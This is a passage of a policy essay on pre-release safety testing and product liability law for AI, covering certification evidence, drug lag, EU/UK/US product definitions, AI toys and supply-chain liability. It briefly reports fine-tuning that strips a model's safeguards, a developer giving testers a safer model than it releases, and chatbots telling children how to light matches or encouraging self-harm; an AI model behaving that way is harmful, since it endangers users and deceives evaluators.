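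The survey's design was better than the interest behind it might suggest. According to Nemko's *Product Compliance in Europe* (2023), the buyers picked well-known and unknown brands at random from shops in seven countries, and a laboratory with no ties to the TIC Council did the testing. The buyers deliberately left out anything with a sign of third-party assessment. The survey is therefore good evidence that unsafe self-declared goods are easy to buy, but it included no certified goods for comparison. We can also learn little from it about careful manufacturers who self-declare for the CE mark and buy a voluntary certificate as well, because their products were excluded.

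Gas cookers are a better test of compulsory certification because European law already requires it for them. In June 2026 the European Commission (2026) published results for 74 barbecues, camping cookers and gas stoves that authorities in 13 countries had obtained from shops and websites, and 73% failed. For 31% of the sample, the failures were formal, with documents or markings missing. Another 42% had performance problems, most commonly with safety at high temperature.

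That is a poor record for a category with compulsory outside examination. Authorities often look for suspicious products, so the figure may be far higher than the rate across all gas appliances on sale. The seller may never have gone to a notified body, or the factory may have changed the design after the examination. A laboratory that only tests what it receives also cannot tell whether the manufacturer has sent a "golden sample" prepared specially to pass. IFIA itself cites this weakness as a reason to prefer full certification with factory visits to testing alone. An AI developer could similarly give a tester a more cautious version of a model than the one it releases.

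Protective equipment such as helmets and respirators shows a similar pattern. *Combatting Substandard PPE* (2026), from the BSIF, a British trade body for safety suppliers, reports that 43% of products failed the technical tests and 82% failed once missing documents and markings were counted. Among products from the BSIF's registered suppliers, 96% complied. However, suppliers that agree to join a register and have their products checked are not typical, and the BSIF has a reason to recommend them.

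Self-declaration also has costs, which fall largely on the government. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) considered accepting manufacturers' declarations instead of certificates for workplace electrical equipment, an approach that can involve market surveillance (OSHA 2010). In 2008, the agency estimated that running such a system would cost it about $360 million a year, compared with about $1 million for overseeing private laboratories (cited by IFIA). These figures leave out what manufacturers pay the laboratories, so they are better evidence of who would bear the cost than of which system is cheaper overall.

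### Toys before and after the 2008 law

The American law on children's products avoids part of the selection problem because it required outside testing for all companies, however careful they were. Toy recalls then fell from 172 in fiscal year 2008 to 50 in 2009 and 31 in 2013, according to the CPSC, and none of the 2013 recalls involved a lead violation.

It is hard to credit laboratory testing with all of this improvement, because the biggest drop came in 2009, when compulsory outside testing covered only a few hazards, such as lead paint and small parts. The CPSC delayed enforcing the testing requirement for the general toy standard, and for lead inside the material, until the end of 2011. The same law also cut the permitted amount of lead in paint from 600 parts per million to 90 and raised the penalties. Retailers had their own reasons to be more careful after the scandals of 2007,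 and recalls were likely to fall anyway after a year with so many. The law as a whole seems to have reduced lead hazards, but these counts can't show how much of the improvement came from testing.

The costs were easier to see, and small companies complained loudly. A laboratory charges the same fee for a small batch as for a large one. If the tests for a wooden doll cost $500, they add $10 to the price of each doll in a batch of 50 and one cent in a batch of 50,000. Someone who carves toys at home and sells only a few of each design has to pay for new tests for every design.

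Congress amended the law in August 2011 to give some relief. A company with no more than $1 million in annual sales of consumer products, a limit that rises with inflation, could register as a small batch manufacturer. It could then skip some outside testing for any product if it made no more than 7,500 units of that product a year. It still had to use an outside laboratory to test for the hazards that Congress considered most serious, including lead paint and small parts, and its toys still had to meet every limit. The amendment also exempted ordinary books and most second-hand children's goods from the limits on lead content.

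A fixed fee for testing AI models would burden small developers in the same way. The 2011 amendment is a precedent for easing that burden without a full exemption, since it kept the duty to test for the worst hazards. But its approach depends on small producers doing less harm because they sell fewer toys, whereas a small AI developer can release a model that millions of people download.

### Goods sold through online marketplaces

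Every check before sale depends on the authorities being able to find and punish the seller. Toy makers say that this is a problem online. For its *Shopping Exercise 2025*, Toy Industries of Europe (2025) commissioned tests of 70 toys offered on online platforms by sellers outside the EU. An accredited laboratory, also a notified body for toys, found that 96% broke EU rules and 86% had serious safety issues.

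The association represents established toy companies that compete with these sellers. Its sample included toys with well-known dangers, such as magnetic toys, slime and projectiles, and its experts chose the tests according to each toy's risks, so the results cannot represent all toys sold online. But consumer groups, which do not share the toy companies' commercial interest, report similar problems. TACD (2025), a joint report by organisations in the EU, the UK and the United States, gathers investigations that found unsafe electronics, toys and baby products on marketplaces in all three.

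A stricter rule requiring laboratory tests would do little to keep these toys off the market. Their sellers ignore the existing rules and would ignore this one too, while law-abiding competitors would pay for the tests. The consumer groups therefore ask for stronger enforcement and more accountability from the platforms.

### Drug lag

Approval requirements can also do harm by keeping useful products from people who need them. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, Congress required companies to prove that new medicines were effective as well as safe. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman used the years before 1962 to estimate how many new drugs would have appeared without the law, and compared that with the actual number. The number of genuinely new drugs had fallen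 by more than half, from about 40 a year to about 16. He found little sign that the law had saved patients much money on useless drugs, and concluded that it had harmed them more than it helped. Around the same time, the pharmacologist William Wardell showed that many medicines were reaching patients in Britain before patients in the United States, a delay that became known as the drug lag.

Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and that it fell in other countries too. They also objected to counting all new drugs equally, because losing a minor variation on an existing pill matters much less than losing a new cancer treatment. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tried to separate the law's effect from the wider decline by comparing the United States with Britain. Over the 1960s,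 the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. On that evidence, American regulation did slow innovation, but much of the decline had other causes. Britain had also tightened its controls in those years, so the comparison was not with an unregulated country.

Later experience suggests that a review can be strict without being slow. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers. Reviews became faster, though companies still had to prove that their drugs worked. *Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2012) found that between 2001 and 2010 the FDA's first review of a new drug took a median of 303 days, less time than first reviews by the European and Canadian regulators.

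The 303 days do not include the years of trials before an application. A ten-month review is a tolerable delay for a medicine that doctors may prescribe for decades. AI developers often replace a model in less time than that, so a review that long could end after the model had gone out of use.

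## Whether an AI model is a product in law

Premise 2, that AI models resemble dangerous products in the respects that matter, is mainly a claim about risk. But however dangerous something is, product law covers it only if it meets the relevant statute's definition of a product, and each statute has its own.

Safety law sets the conditions for selling something, while liability law determines when an injured person can claim compensation from the company. A chatbot can be a product under one and not the other. A government can require tests for a chatbot without calling it a product. The EU's AI Act, for example, imposes duties on "AI systems" and "models". The definition of a product still matters because it determines which existing rules and authorities cover AI and where a legislature would have to write new law.

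The answers differ most clearly for a teddy bear with a built-in chatbot, a chatbot that people use in a browser, and an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

### Britain: items and goods

The *Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025* lets ministers write safety rules for products sold in the UK. According to Jones Day's *Product Regulation and Metrology Bill Receives Royal Assent* (2025), the Act defines a product as a tangible item. The definition in UK Parliament's *Product Regulation and Metrology Bill [HL]* was "a tangible item that results from a method of production". The teddy bear fits this definition, but the browser chatbot and the open-weight model do not, because the customer receives no physical object.

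Section 2 of the Act allows rules on the bear's software, because it covers a product's components, "whether tangible or intangible", and specifies that intangible components include software. It also allows rules on assessment and certification. Ministers could therefore require an outside body to certify the chatbot in the bear, but they could not use this Act to require the same for an identical chatbot in a browser. A chatbot toy faces no such duty until ministers make the regulations.

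Great Britain's product liability law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, lets people injured by a defective product claim compensation without proving that the producer was at fault. The Act defines a product as "any goods or electricity", including components. Parliament chose this definition before people downloaded software at home. In a 1996 case about a faulty program that a council had bought, one appeal judge suggested that a disk carrying a program counts as goods but the program alone does not.

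The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of senior lawyers and judges, takes a similar view of AI. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* reports that the taskforce concluded that strict liability (liability without fault) typically applies only when AI is embedded in a tangible product. A child hurt by a faulty toy bear with AI built in could claim under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, but someone hurt by following a browser chatbot's advice would generally have to prove negligence, or that the company was careless.

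The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, asked in its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) whether the definition of a product should change to accommodate intangible technology. Under its provisional answer, published in October 2026 and summarised in *Product liability*, software and AI systems would count as products whether supplied on a physical medium or digitally, and a download would be a form of supply. The definition would also include the design features of social media platforms.

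If Parliament adopted these proposals, the bear and the browser chatbot would both be products. The open-weight model probably would be too, but not everyone who publishes one would be liable. The 1987 Act has a defence for people who supply something outside a business and without seeking profit, and the Law Commission wants to keep the existing defences with some updates. A student who posts a model online as a hobby could probably rely on that defence. A company that gives away a model to attract customers would find it harder. Pinsent Masons notes that the review also considers software that people modify after downloading it, as often happens with open-weight models.

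These changes are not imminent, because the consultation runs until 14 January 2027 and the Commission expects to publish its final report late that year. The law will change sooner in Northern Ireland, which has to implement the EU's new liability rules, according to CMS's *Product Liability reform*.

### The European Union: any item, and software by name

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation defines a product as "any item" that a business supplies to consumers or that consumers are likely to use. The definition applies whether or not they pay and whether or not the item comes as part of a service, so being free would not exempt a chatbot.

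The regulation's definition of a product does not mention software. The regulation plainly covers AI inside a physical product, because manufacturers must consider a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" when they assess its safety. Lawyers disagree about whether a program on its own counts as an "item" under the definition. The legislators did not write "tangible", which supports a broad reading. But many duties, such as putting a batch or serial number on the product or its packaging, were clearly designed for physical objects.

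The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, is much clearer. Its definition of a product includes software, along with electricity and raw materials. Under the preamble, software counts however the customer gets it, including through cloud services. The browser chatbot is therefore a product for the purposes of compensation, even though its status under the safety regulation is doubtful.

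*EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports two other changes that directly affect chatbots. Claimants can recover damages for psychological harm, and a manufacturer is responsible for defects that arise after sale while it still controls the product. A developer that updates its chatbot every few weeks keeps that control for as long as it runs the service.

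Companies may also try to use an exception in the directive's preamble, which says that information is not a product and so the rules do not cover the content of an e-book or a media file. The EU's Court of Justice similarly held in 2021, under the older directive, that bad advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction.

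A chatbot developer could argue that a dangerous answer is bad information too. The argument is probably weaker for a chatbot, because the answer comes from the software's own operation, and the directive names AI systems as software. But a court will have to decide how far the horseradish ruling extends.

The open-weight model is the hardest of the three cases under the directive. Free and open-source software is exempt if its supplier is not acting commercially. The preamble treats supply as commercial if it is in exchange for money or, in most cases, personal data. It is less clear on whether a company is acting commercially when it publishes a model for free to strengthen its other business. The preamble also refers to AI systems rather than models, and a file of parameters does nothing until another program runs it. But if a toy company builds the model into a toy bear, the model becomes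 a component of a product, and the exemption does not protect the toy company.

The directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that the EU corrected this date from 9 December in the original text. Each EU country must write the rules into national law, and by August 2026 only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another twelve had prepared drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. Reed Smith expected Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands to adopt their laws in the autumn.

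The delay matters to claimants because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. In a country that misses the deadline, someone suing a chatbot developer would still depend on the old national law, though judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows.

### The United States: articles, services and ideas

The Consumer Product Safety Act covers "any article, or component part thereof" that a company makes or distributes for consumers to use at home, at school, in recreation or elsewhere. It excludes several goods covered by other laws, such as cars and medicines. The CPSC therefore has authority over the bear, and arguably over its software as a component. "Article" normally means a physical thing, so the Act probably doesn't cover the browser chatbot or the open-weight model.

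Judges in each state decide most questions of liability. Many start from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, which defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things can count as products if people buy and use them in a sufficiently similar way, but services do not. The classification matters because a company can be strictly liable for a defective product, while a customer injured by a service normally has to prove negligence.

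Courts also exclude ideas from what counts as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product. But it accepted that aeronautical charts are products, comparing them to a compass, and suggested that software might be a product too.

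A browser chatbot is software, like a navigation program; the company runs it continuously, like a service; and its output is text, like the mushroom book. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Geistfeld on When Information Functions as a Product* (2026), American courts ask whether the information an AI system produces functions like a tangible product. The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld accepts this method but argues that it lacks a foundation, because nobody has properly explained why tangibility should affect the choice between strict liability and negligence.

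One way to decide whether software is a product is to consider its functions separately. In 2023 a federal judge in California, hearing claims that social media had harmed young people, compared individual functions of the platforms with physical products. The judge let claims proceed over missing parental controls and screen-time limits, among other things (Sharkey, 2024, *A Products Liability Framework for AI*). A month earlier, a state judge in Los Angeles had rejected product liability claims against the same companies but allowed the case to continue as a negligence case.

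### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known American ruling on whether a chatbot is a product came in May 2025, in a case brought by Megan Garcia. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented and imitated personalities. Garcia sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, alleging among other things that the app was defectively designed and gave inadequate warnings.

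The companies asked Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, to dismiss the case before trial, but she let most of it continue. She treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as failing to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it. The court in the mushroom case drew the same distinction. The ruling doesn't resolve how to treat a claim that the defect is the model's tendency to say certain things, because that tendency is a design choice and also determines the words.

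Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. Judge Conway allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. She declined to end the case on First Amendment grounds before hearing the evidence. Some news reports wrongly said she had ruled that chatbots have no free-speech protection.

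No jury heard that evidence, because in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, on terms they did not publish. No appeal court reviewed the ruling, and other judges do not have to follow it.

American courts still disagree. In an abstract published in November 2026 and reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), the legal scholar Mindy Duffourc writes that the same online gambling app was a product in one state but not in another. Duffourc also sees a difficulty even where a court does treat AI as a product. Judges are used to finding a defect in a product's fixed condition, such as a cracked wheel, but AI products exhibit behaviour, and the law has standards of behaviour only for people and organisations.

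The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products nationwide and allow injured people to sue in federal court over defective design or inadequate warnings. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse unless it is enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

Even that law would not require anyone to test a model before release. A developer might run more tests for fear of being sued, but it would choose the tests and could keep the results private until a court asked for them. Sharkey, who strongly supports treating AI as a product, wants the FDA to focus less on approval before sale and more on monitoring afterwards. On this view, lawsuits bring out information about new risks while regulators still don't know enough to write good rules. That reasonably describes how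 product law has often developed, but it depends on somebody being hurt first, which advocates of pre-release testing want to avoid.

The table applies the main definitions to the three cases.

| Law | Defining words | Chatbot teddy bear | Browser chatbot | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK safety: 2025 Act | "a tangible item" | Yes, and rules may cover its software | No | No |
| British liability: 1987 Act | "any goods or electricity" | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
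| Law Commission proposal | Includes software and AI systems | Yes | Yes | Probably, with a defence for some non-commercial suppliers |
| EU safety: 2023 regulation | "any item" | Yes, alongside toy law | Disputed | Disputed |
| EU liability: 2024 directive | Includes software | Yes | Yes | Uncertain; exempt if open-source and non-commercial |
| US safety: Consumer Product Safety Act | "any article, or component part thereof" | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
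| US liability: state law | Usually tangible property, or something similar | Yes, at least for the physical toy | Depends on the court and the alleged defect | Unsettled |

### The free-speech objection

In the United States, courts could strike down a duty to test under the First Amendment, even if Congress wrote it into a clear new statute. The amendment restricts laws that limit speech, and courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which stop people from speaking until an official gives permission. The Supreme Court held in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) that any such system faces a heavy presumption that it is unconstitutional.

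Opponents of pre-release review can argue that a chatbot's answers consist of words, which users have a right to receive, and that its developer chooses how to train it much as an editor chooses what to print. On this view, a law that keeps a model off the market until an agency approves it blocks millions of harmless answers along with the dangerous ones. They can add that officials could use the test to punish opinions they dislike, for instance by failing a model that criticises the government. To argue that speech stays protected when the technology is new, they can cite *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors.

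Some lawyers reply that a model's output may not be anyone's speech, since no person chose the words or knew what they would be. Judge Conway took this possibility seriously in *Garcia*, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt in 2024 about social media companies that leave decisions to AI. This reply does not fully answer the objection, because users have their own right to receive information and developers make many deliberate choices about what a model should and should not say.

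A better reply is that the government can regulate what software does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at the program's function. This reasoning makes it easy to defend a test of whether an AI agent deletes files without permission. A test of whether a chatbot gives bad emotional advice is harder to defend, because the harm comes through the meaning of the words.

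The strength of the objection also depends on what the law requires. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed states to review films before screening only if the censor had to justify a ban, decided quickly and went promptly to court. A medicine-style approval that took ten months would fall far short of those conditions. The objection is much weaker against a duty to run specified tests and keep the results on file, like the technical file for the European air fryer, because the developer would remain free to release the model. Such a law could still be vulnerable in court if it forced companies to publish their views on disputed subjects.

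The objection may be strongest for open-weight models. Their developers release them by publishing a file, and a rule against publishing looks more like a classic prior restraint than a rule about running a commercial service does. But developers cannot take the file back once people have copied it, which is the best reason for testing it before release.

The same objection carries less weight in Europe. The European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds the UK, protects freedom of expression but does not forbid prior restraints outright. Judges closely examine whether they are necessary and proportionate.

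### The talking teddy bear

AI toys are the easiest AI products to bring within product law, since every definition in the table covers the toy itself. They are still a hard case because toy rules were written for physical and chemical dangers.

In 2025 the American consumer group U.S. PIRG tested several toys with built-in chatbots. One was Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy that ran on an OpenAI model. In long conversations it told the testers how to light matches, suggested where to find knives and discussed sexual practices in detail. OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access to its models, and FoloToy withdrew the bear briefly for a safety review.

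The laboratory tests that American law requires for toys do not cover what a toy says. A talking teddy bear could therefore pass every required test, carry a valid Children's Product Certificate and still explain to a five-year-old how to light a match.

The CPSC might be able to act against that bear after sale, because a child who follows the instructions could start a fire. It would find it harder to act on sexual conversation or emotional dependence, since the Consumer Product Safety Act covers death, physical injury and illness. Some American politicians want to go further. In December 2025 Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to toy companies to ask how they test their chatbots. The following month Steve Padilla, a state senator in California, proposed a four-year ban on selling toys with companion chatbots to children.

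From August 2030, the EU's new toy regulation will require manufacturers assessing a digital toy to consider risks to children's mental health where relevant, as well as choking and chemical hazards. Unless European standards bodies have written a harmonised standard for conversations with children by then, a teddy bear with a chatbot would need testing by a notified body, which is independent of the manufacturer, even if an ordinary bear from the same factory did not. The EU AI Act determines whether the bear's AI also counts as high-risk.

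That notified body could quickly test the strength of a talking bear's seams, but it would have no agreed method for deciding how attached a child may safely become to the bear. The toy's most important part may also run on a server that another company controls.

In November 2026, the signatories of a British letter asked for a ban on AI toys for under-16s. Under a ban, nobody would have to decide how safe a toy's chatbot is for children, but children would lose any benefit that a well-designed toy might have, such as help with practising a language. Ministers could instead require testing by using their powers under the 2025 Act, which cover a toy's software as well as its physical parts.

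The age limit in the letter doesn't match existing toy law. British and EU rules define toys as products for children under 14 to play with, while American testing duties apply to products designed mainly for children of 12 or younger. A ban up to age 16 would need its own definition of a toy, and manufacturers would have good reason to look for ways around it. For example, a company could sell the same talking bear as an ornament for adults, or remove the chatbot and offer it as an app that speaks through the bear's Bluetooth speaker.

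Even a perfectly drafted ban would cover only toys. A seven-year-old without the bear could still open the same chatbot in the browser on a parent's phone, where toy law would not apply.

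## Who counts as the manufacturer and who pays for harm

An air fryer usually has one manufacturer, whose name is on the box. With a chatbot, one company may train the model, another may adapt it, and a third may offer it to users. A law that requires "the manufacturer" to test an AI product therefore has to specify which company has that duty. When somebody is hurt, a court has to decide which of them is responsible.

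### Product roles and AI roles

Product law has dealt with long supply chains for decades. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats a company as a manufacturer if it makes a product, has somebody else make it, or puts its own name on it. A supermarket that puts its own brand on kettles made by another company is therefore a manufacturer too. The table matches the product roles with their nearest equivalents in AI. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples.

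| Role in product law | Ordinary example | Nearest AI role | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component maker | The firm that makes an air fryer's thermostat | Model provider | The model can do far more than the final product needs |
| Manufacturer | The air fryer company | Application provider | It often cannot inspect the model it depends on |
| Own-brand seller | A supermarket with its own kettles | A company that puts its name on another firm's chatbot | The match is good |
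| Substantial modifier | A workshop that rebuilds and resells machines | A company that fine-tunes a model | A little training can change behaviour throughout the model |
| Importer | A firm that ships in toys | Often nobody | Users may connect directly to a server abroad |
| Distributor | A shop | A reseller or app store | The developer can keep changing the product after the sale |
| Business customer | A café that uses an air fryer | Deployer | The deployer may decide what the AI does, and for whom |

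Deployers are the hardest party to fit into product law. An organisation that deploys a chatbot may write its instructions, choose its users and connect it to other software, all of which can affect its safety, whereas a café can do little to alter the safety of its air fryer. Yet the EU directive does not make an organisation liable just for deploying a product.

The comparison between a model provider and a component maker is also imperfect. A thermostat maker can test its part against the temperatures the air fryer company specifies. A model provider may have thousands of customers and not know what most of them are building. The application provider knows the use but cannot see how the model was trained. A testing duty on only one of them would miss some of the dangers.

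### When modifying a model makes a company its provider

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The Act does not specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the result. The European Commission (2025) addressed this in its July guidelines, which treat the modifier as a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models).

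As a guide, the Commission looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual calculations. If a laboratory used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model, another company would exceed the threshold by using more than 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify it. A start-up that fine-tuned the model with 10²¹ FLOP would use 1/20,000 of the threshold amount.

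Many laboratories keep secret how much compute they used for training. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate that amount for the original model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. A modifier that exceeds the threshold normally has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier takes on the systemic-risk duties for the new model and must notify the Commission.

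A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that many European businesses modify existing models, and that small changes should not burden them with all of a provider's obligations. The aim is sensible, and according to the guidelines few modifications currently reach the computing-power threshold. But computing power is a poor measure of danger. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues stripped the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. The Commission calls its threshold "indicative", so it could still treat a small but dangerous modification as significant. A start-up that made such a modification would probably assume from the guidelines that it was exempt from the provider's duties.

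The liability directive uses a different test, with no computing threshold. Where product safety rules do not define a substantial modification, the directive defines it as a change to the product's performance, purpose or type that the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and that creates a new hazard or increases the risk. A company could therefore fine-tune a model without becoming its provider under the AI Act, and still have to pay compensation as a manufacturer if the modified model harms someone.

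A company can also become a model's provider without changing the model. If a laboratory clearly forbids the use of its model in the EU and a start-up sells an app built on it there anyway, the Commission treats the start-up as the model's provider.

Unless their model poses systemic risk, open-source developers do not have to write technical documentation for the authorities or the companies that use the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Commission reads "open-source" strictly. A licence does not qualify if it bans commercial use or requires large companies to ask for a separate licence. A developer also loses the exemption if it offers the model only on its own website and shows advertisements there.

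The liability directive's exemption for non-commercial open-source software is fair to volunteers, who earn nothing from products others build with their software. The exemption may also leave an injured person with only one company to sue.

### A companion app in a school

Suppose an American laboratory sells access to a general-purpose model. A start-up fine-tunes it on affectionate conversations and sells it as a companion app. A school licenses the app for lonely pupils. A 14-year-old girl comes to depend on it, the app encourages her to stop eating, and she needs hospital treatment.

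Before release in the EU, the laboratory must document the model and give the start-up the information needed to build on it. If the model poses systemic risk, the laboratory must also assess and reduce that risk. The start-up has the duties of an application provider, but its modest fine-tuning does not normally make it the model's provider. The school is a deployer and has no general duty to test the app. In the UK, no general law requires the laboratory or the start-up to test for this kind of harm before release. However, data protection law probably requires the school to assess the risks to its pupils' personal data. The United States has no general federal testing duty either. California requires companion chatbot operators to have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide, and people injured by a violation can sue.

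### Suing in the EU

Under the new directive, the girl's family would probably sue the start-up first, as the app's manufacturer. They could also sue the laboratory if a defect in its model made the app defective. If both companies are liable, she can claim the full amount from either, which matters if the start-up has run out of money. A contract cannot limit what the companies owe her, though they may still argue over how to divide the compensation between them.

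The laboratory would probably reply that the start-up's design caused the defect. A component maker has a defence if the defect is due to the final product's design. This defence is easy to apply when a sound thermostat is fitted in the wrong place, but much harder when both companies trained the model that wrote the harmful messages. If the start-up fine-tuned the model through the laboratory's own service, the laboratory also authorised the change, so it would struggle to argue that the defect arose after the model had left its control.

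The girl has to prove her injury, the defect and the link between them. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, such as conversation logs and test results, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the app was defective if:

- a company fails to disclose that evidence;
- the app breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
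- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary or foreseeable use.

Under a further rule, if the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the girl needs to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. She does not have to explain how the model works. The companies can rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules would strengthen a testing duty. At present, a start-up that never tested its app on conversations with teenagers may have no embarrassing results to disclose. If the law required that test as a safety measure, a court could presume the untested app was defective, even if no regulator had noticed the missing test.

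The school would normally fall outside the directive, because it neither made the app nor supplied it as a business. If it had put its own name on the app, the family could argue that it was an own-brand manufacturer. Otherwise they would have to show under national law that the school was careless. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, including those against organisations that use AI, but it later withdrew the proposal. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for such a law. Members of the European Parliament disagree about reviving the proposal, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

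The girl might also live in a country that has not yet written the directive into national law. Five days before the new rules were due, Austria still had no government bill before parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

### Suing in the UK

In Great Britain, strict product liability probably does not cover an app without a physical product, so the girl would have to prove negligence. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement on AI harms, the Taskforce expects careless users and developers of narrowly targeted applications to be more readily liable for negligence. In this example, those are the school and the start-up. The statement is guidance and does not bind judges (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026).

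The school might be liable even if its own staff were careful. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a pupil suffered a severe brain injury in a school swimming lesson run by an outside contractor. The Supreme Court held that a school that contracts out part of its teaching or supervision can remain responsible for the contractor's negligence, under what lawyers call a non-delegable duty. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the taskforce expanded its analysis of such duties in its final statement. A court might not extend the swimming case to an app that pupils use alone at home, but a companion used under a teacher's supervision seems closer to it.

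Contracts then determine who bears the final cost. Suppose the school pays the start-up £5,000 a year and their contract caps the start-up's liability to the school at one year's fees. If the school has to pay the girl £200,000 and the cap survives a legal challenge, the school or its insurer loses £195,000. The start-up may have agreed to similar terms with the laboratory.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised this arrangement in September 2026. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* found that powerful developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. Those deployers often have fewer resources and are less able to spot risks or prevent harm. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed inadequate liability and redress among its ten gaps.

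The human rights committee wants responsibility to fall on whoever is best able to prevent harm. That would often be the developer, but a school, for example, knows which of its pupils are vulnerable and can switch an app off. The committee allows for this by recommending that everyone in a high-risk system's supply chain have due diligence duties that vary with their role, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026).

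### Suing in the United States

In the United States, the girl's claim would depend on her state. She could sue the start-up for negligence and, if the court treated the app as a product, for defective design. Holding the laboratory liable would be harder. Many courts hold the supplier of a component that is not itself defective liable only if the supplier substantially participated in integrating it into the product and the integration made the product defective.

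The rule came up in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, where Judge Conway let the claim against Google proceed partly because the family had plausibly alleged that Google took part in integrating its models into Character.AI. A laboratory that only sells access to a model and knows nothing about the app would have a better defence. This gives laboratories a perverse reason not to learn too much about what their customers are building. If the school is public, it may have immunity under state law, which could leave the start-up as the only realistic defendant.

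### What a certificate does to liability

Suppose an independent body had tested and certified the app before the school licensed it. In the EU, the companies could show the court that they had met the relevant safety requirements, but the girl could still win. Compliance does not create a presumption that the app was safe, although breaking a safety rule can lead to a presumption that it was defective. The directive allows a regulatory compliance defence only where obeying the law caused the defect, for example if a statute had required the feature that hurt her.

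Britain has a similarly narrow defence, but English judges can still give considerable weight to a regulator's or certifier's decision. The High Court did so in *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), when it rejected a claim over a fractured artificial hip.

In the United States, whether following safety rules protects a company from liability depends on the statute. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, complying with a federal safety rule does not relieve a company of liability under state common law, so a toy maker with a valid Children's Product Certificate can still lose in court.

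High-risk medical devices are different because federal approval can shield their makers from state-law claims. In 1996 a balloon catheter burst while a doctor was using it to open Charles Riegel's blocked artery. Riegel and his wife sued the catheter's maker, Medtronic, under New York law. The FDA had given the catheter full premarket approval, and Congress had barred states from imposing device safety requirements that differ from the federal ones or add to them. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a jury's verdict would impose such a requirement, and blocked the claims by eight votes to one. Patients can still sue if a manufacturer breaks the FDA's requirements.

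The protection does not cover devices cleared as substantially equivalent to an older device, because the FDA has not fully reviewed their safety and effectiveness, as The Regulatory Review's *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability* explains. Medicines do not get the same protection either. A year after *Riegel*, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a musician who had lost an arm keep her damages for an inadequate warning on an FDA-approved drug. Approval alone did not protect the company, and the drug statute had no clause like the one for devices.

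### Legal shields for certified developers

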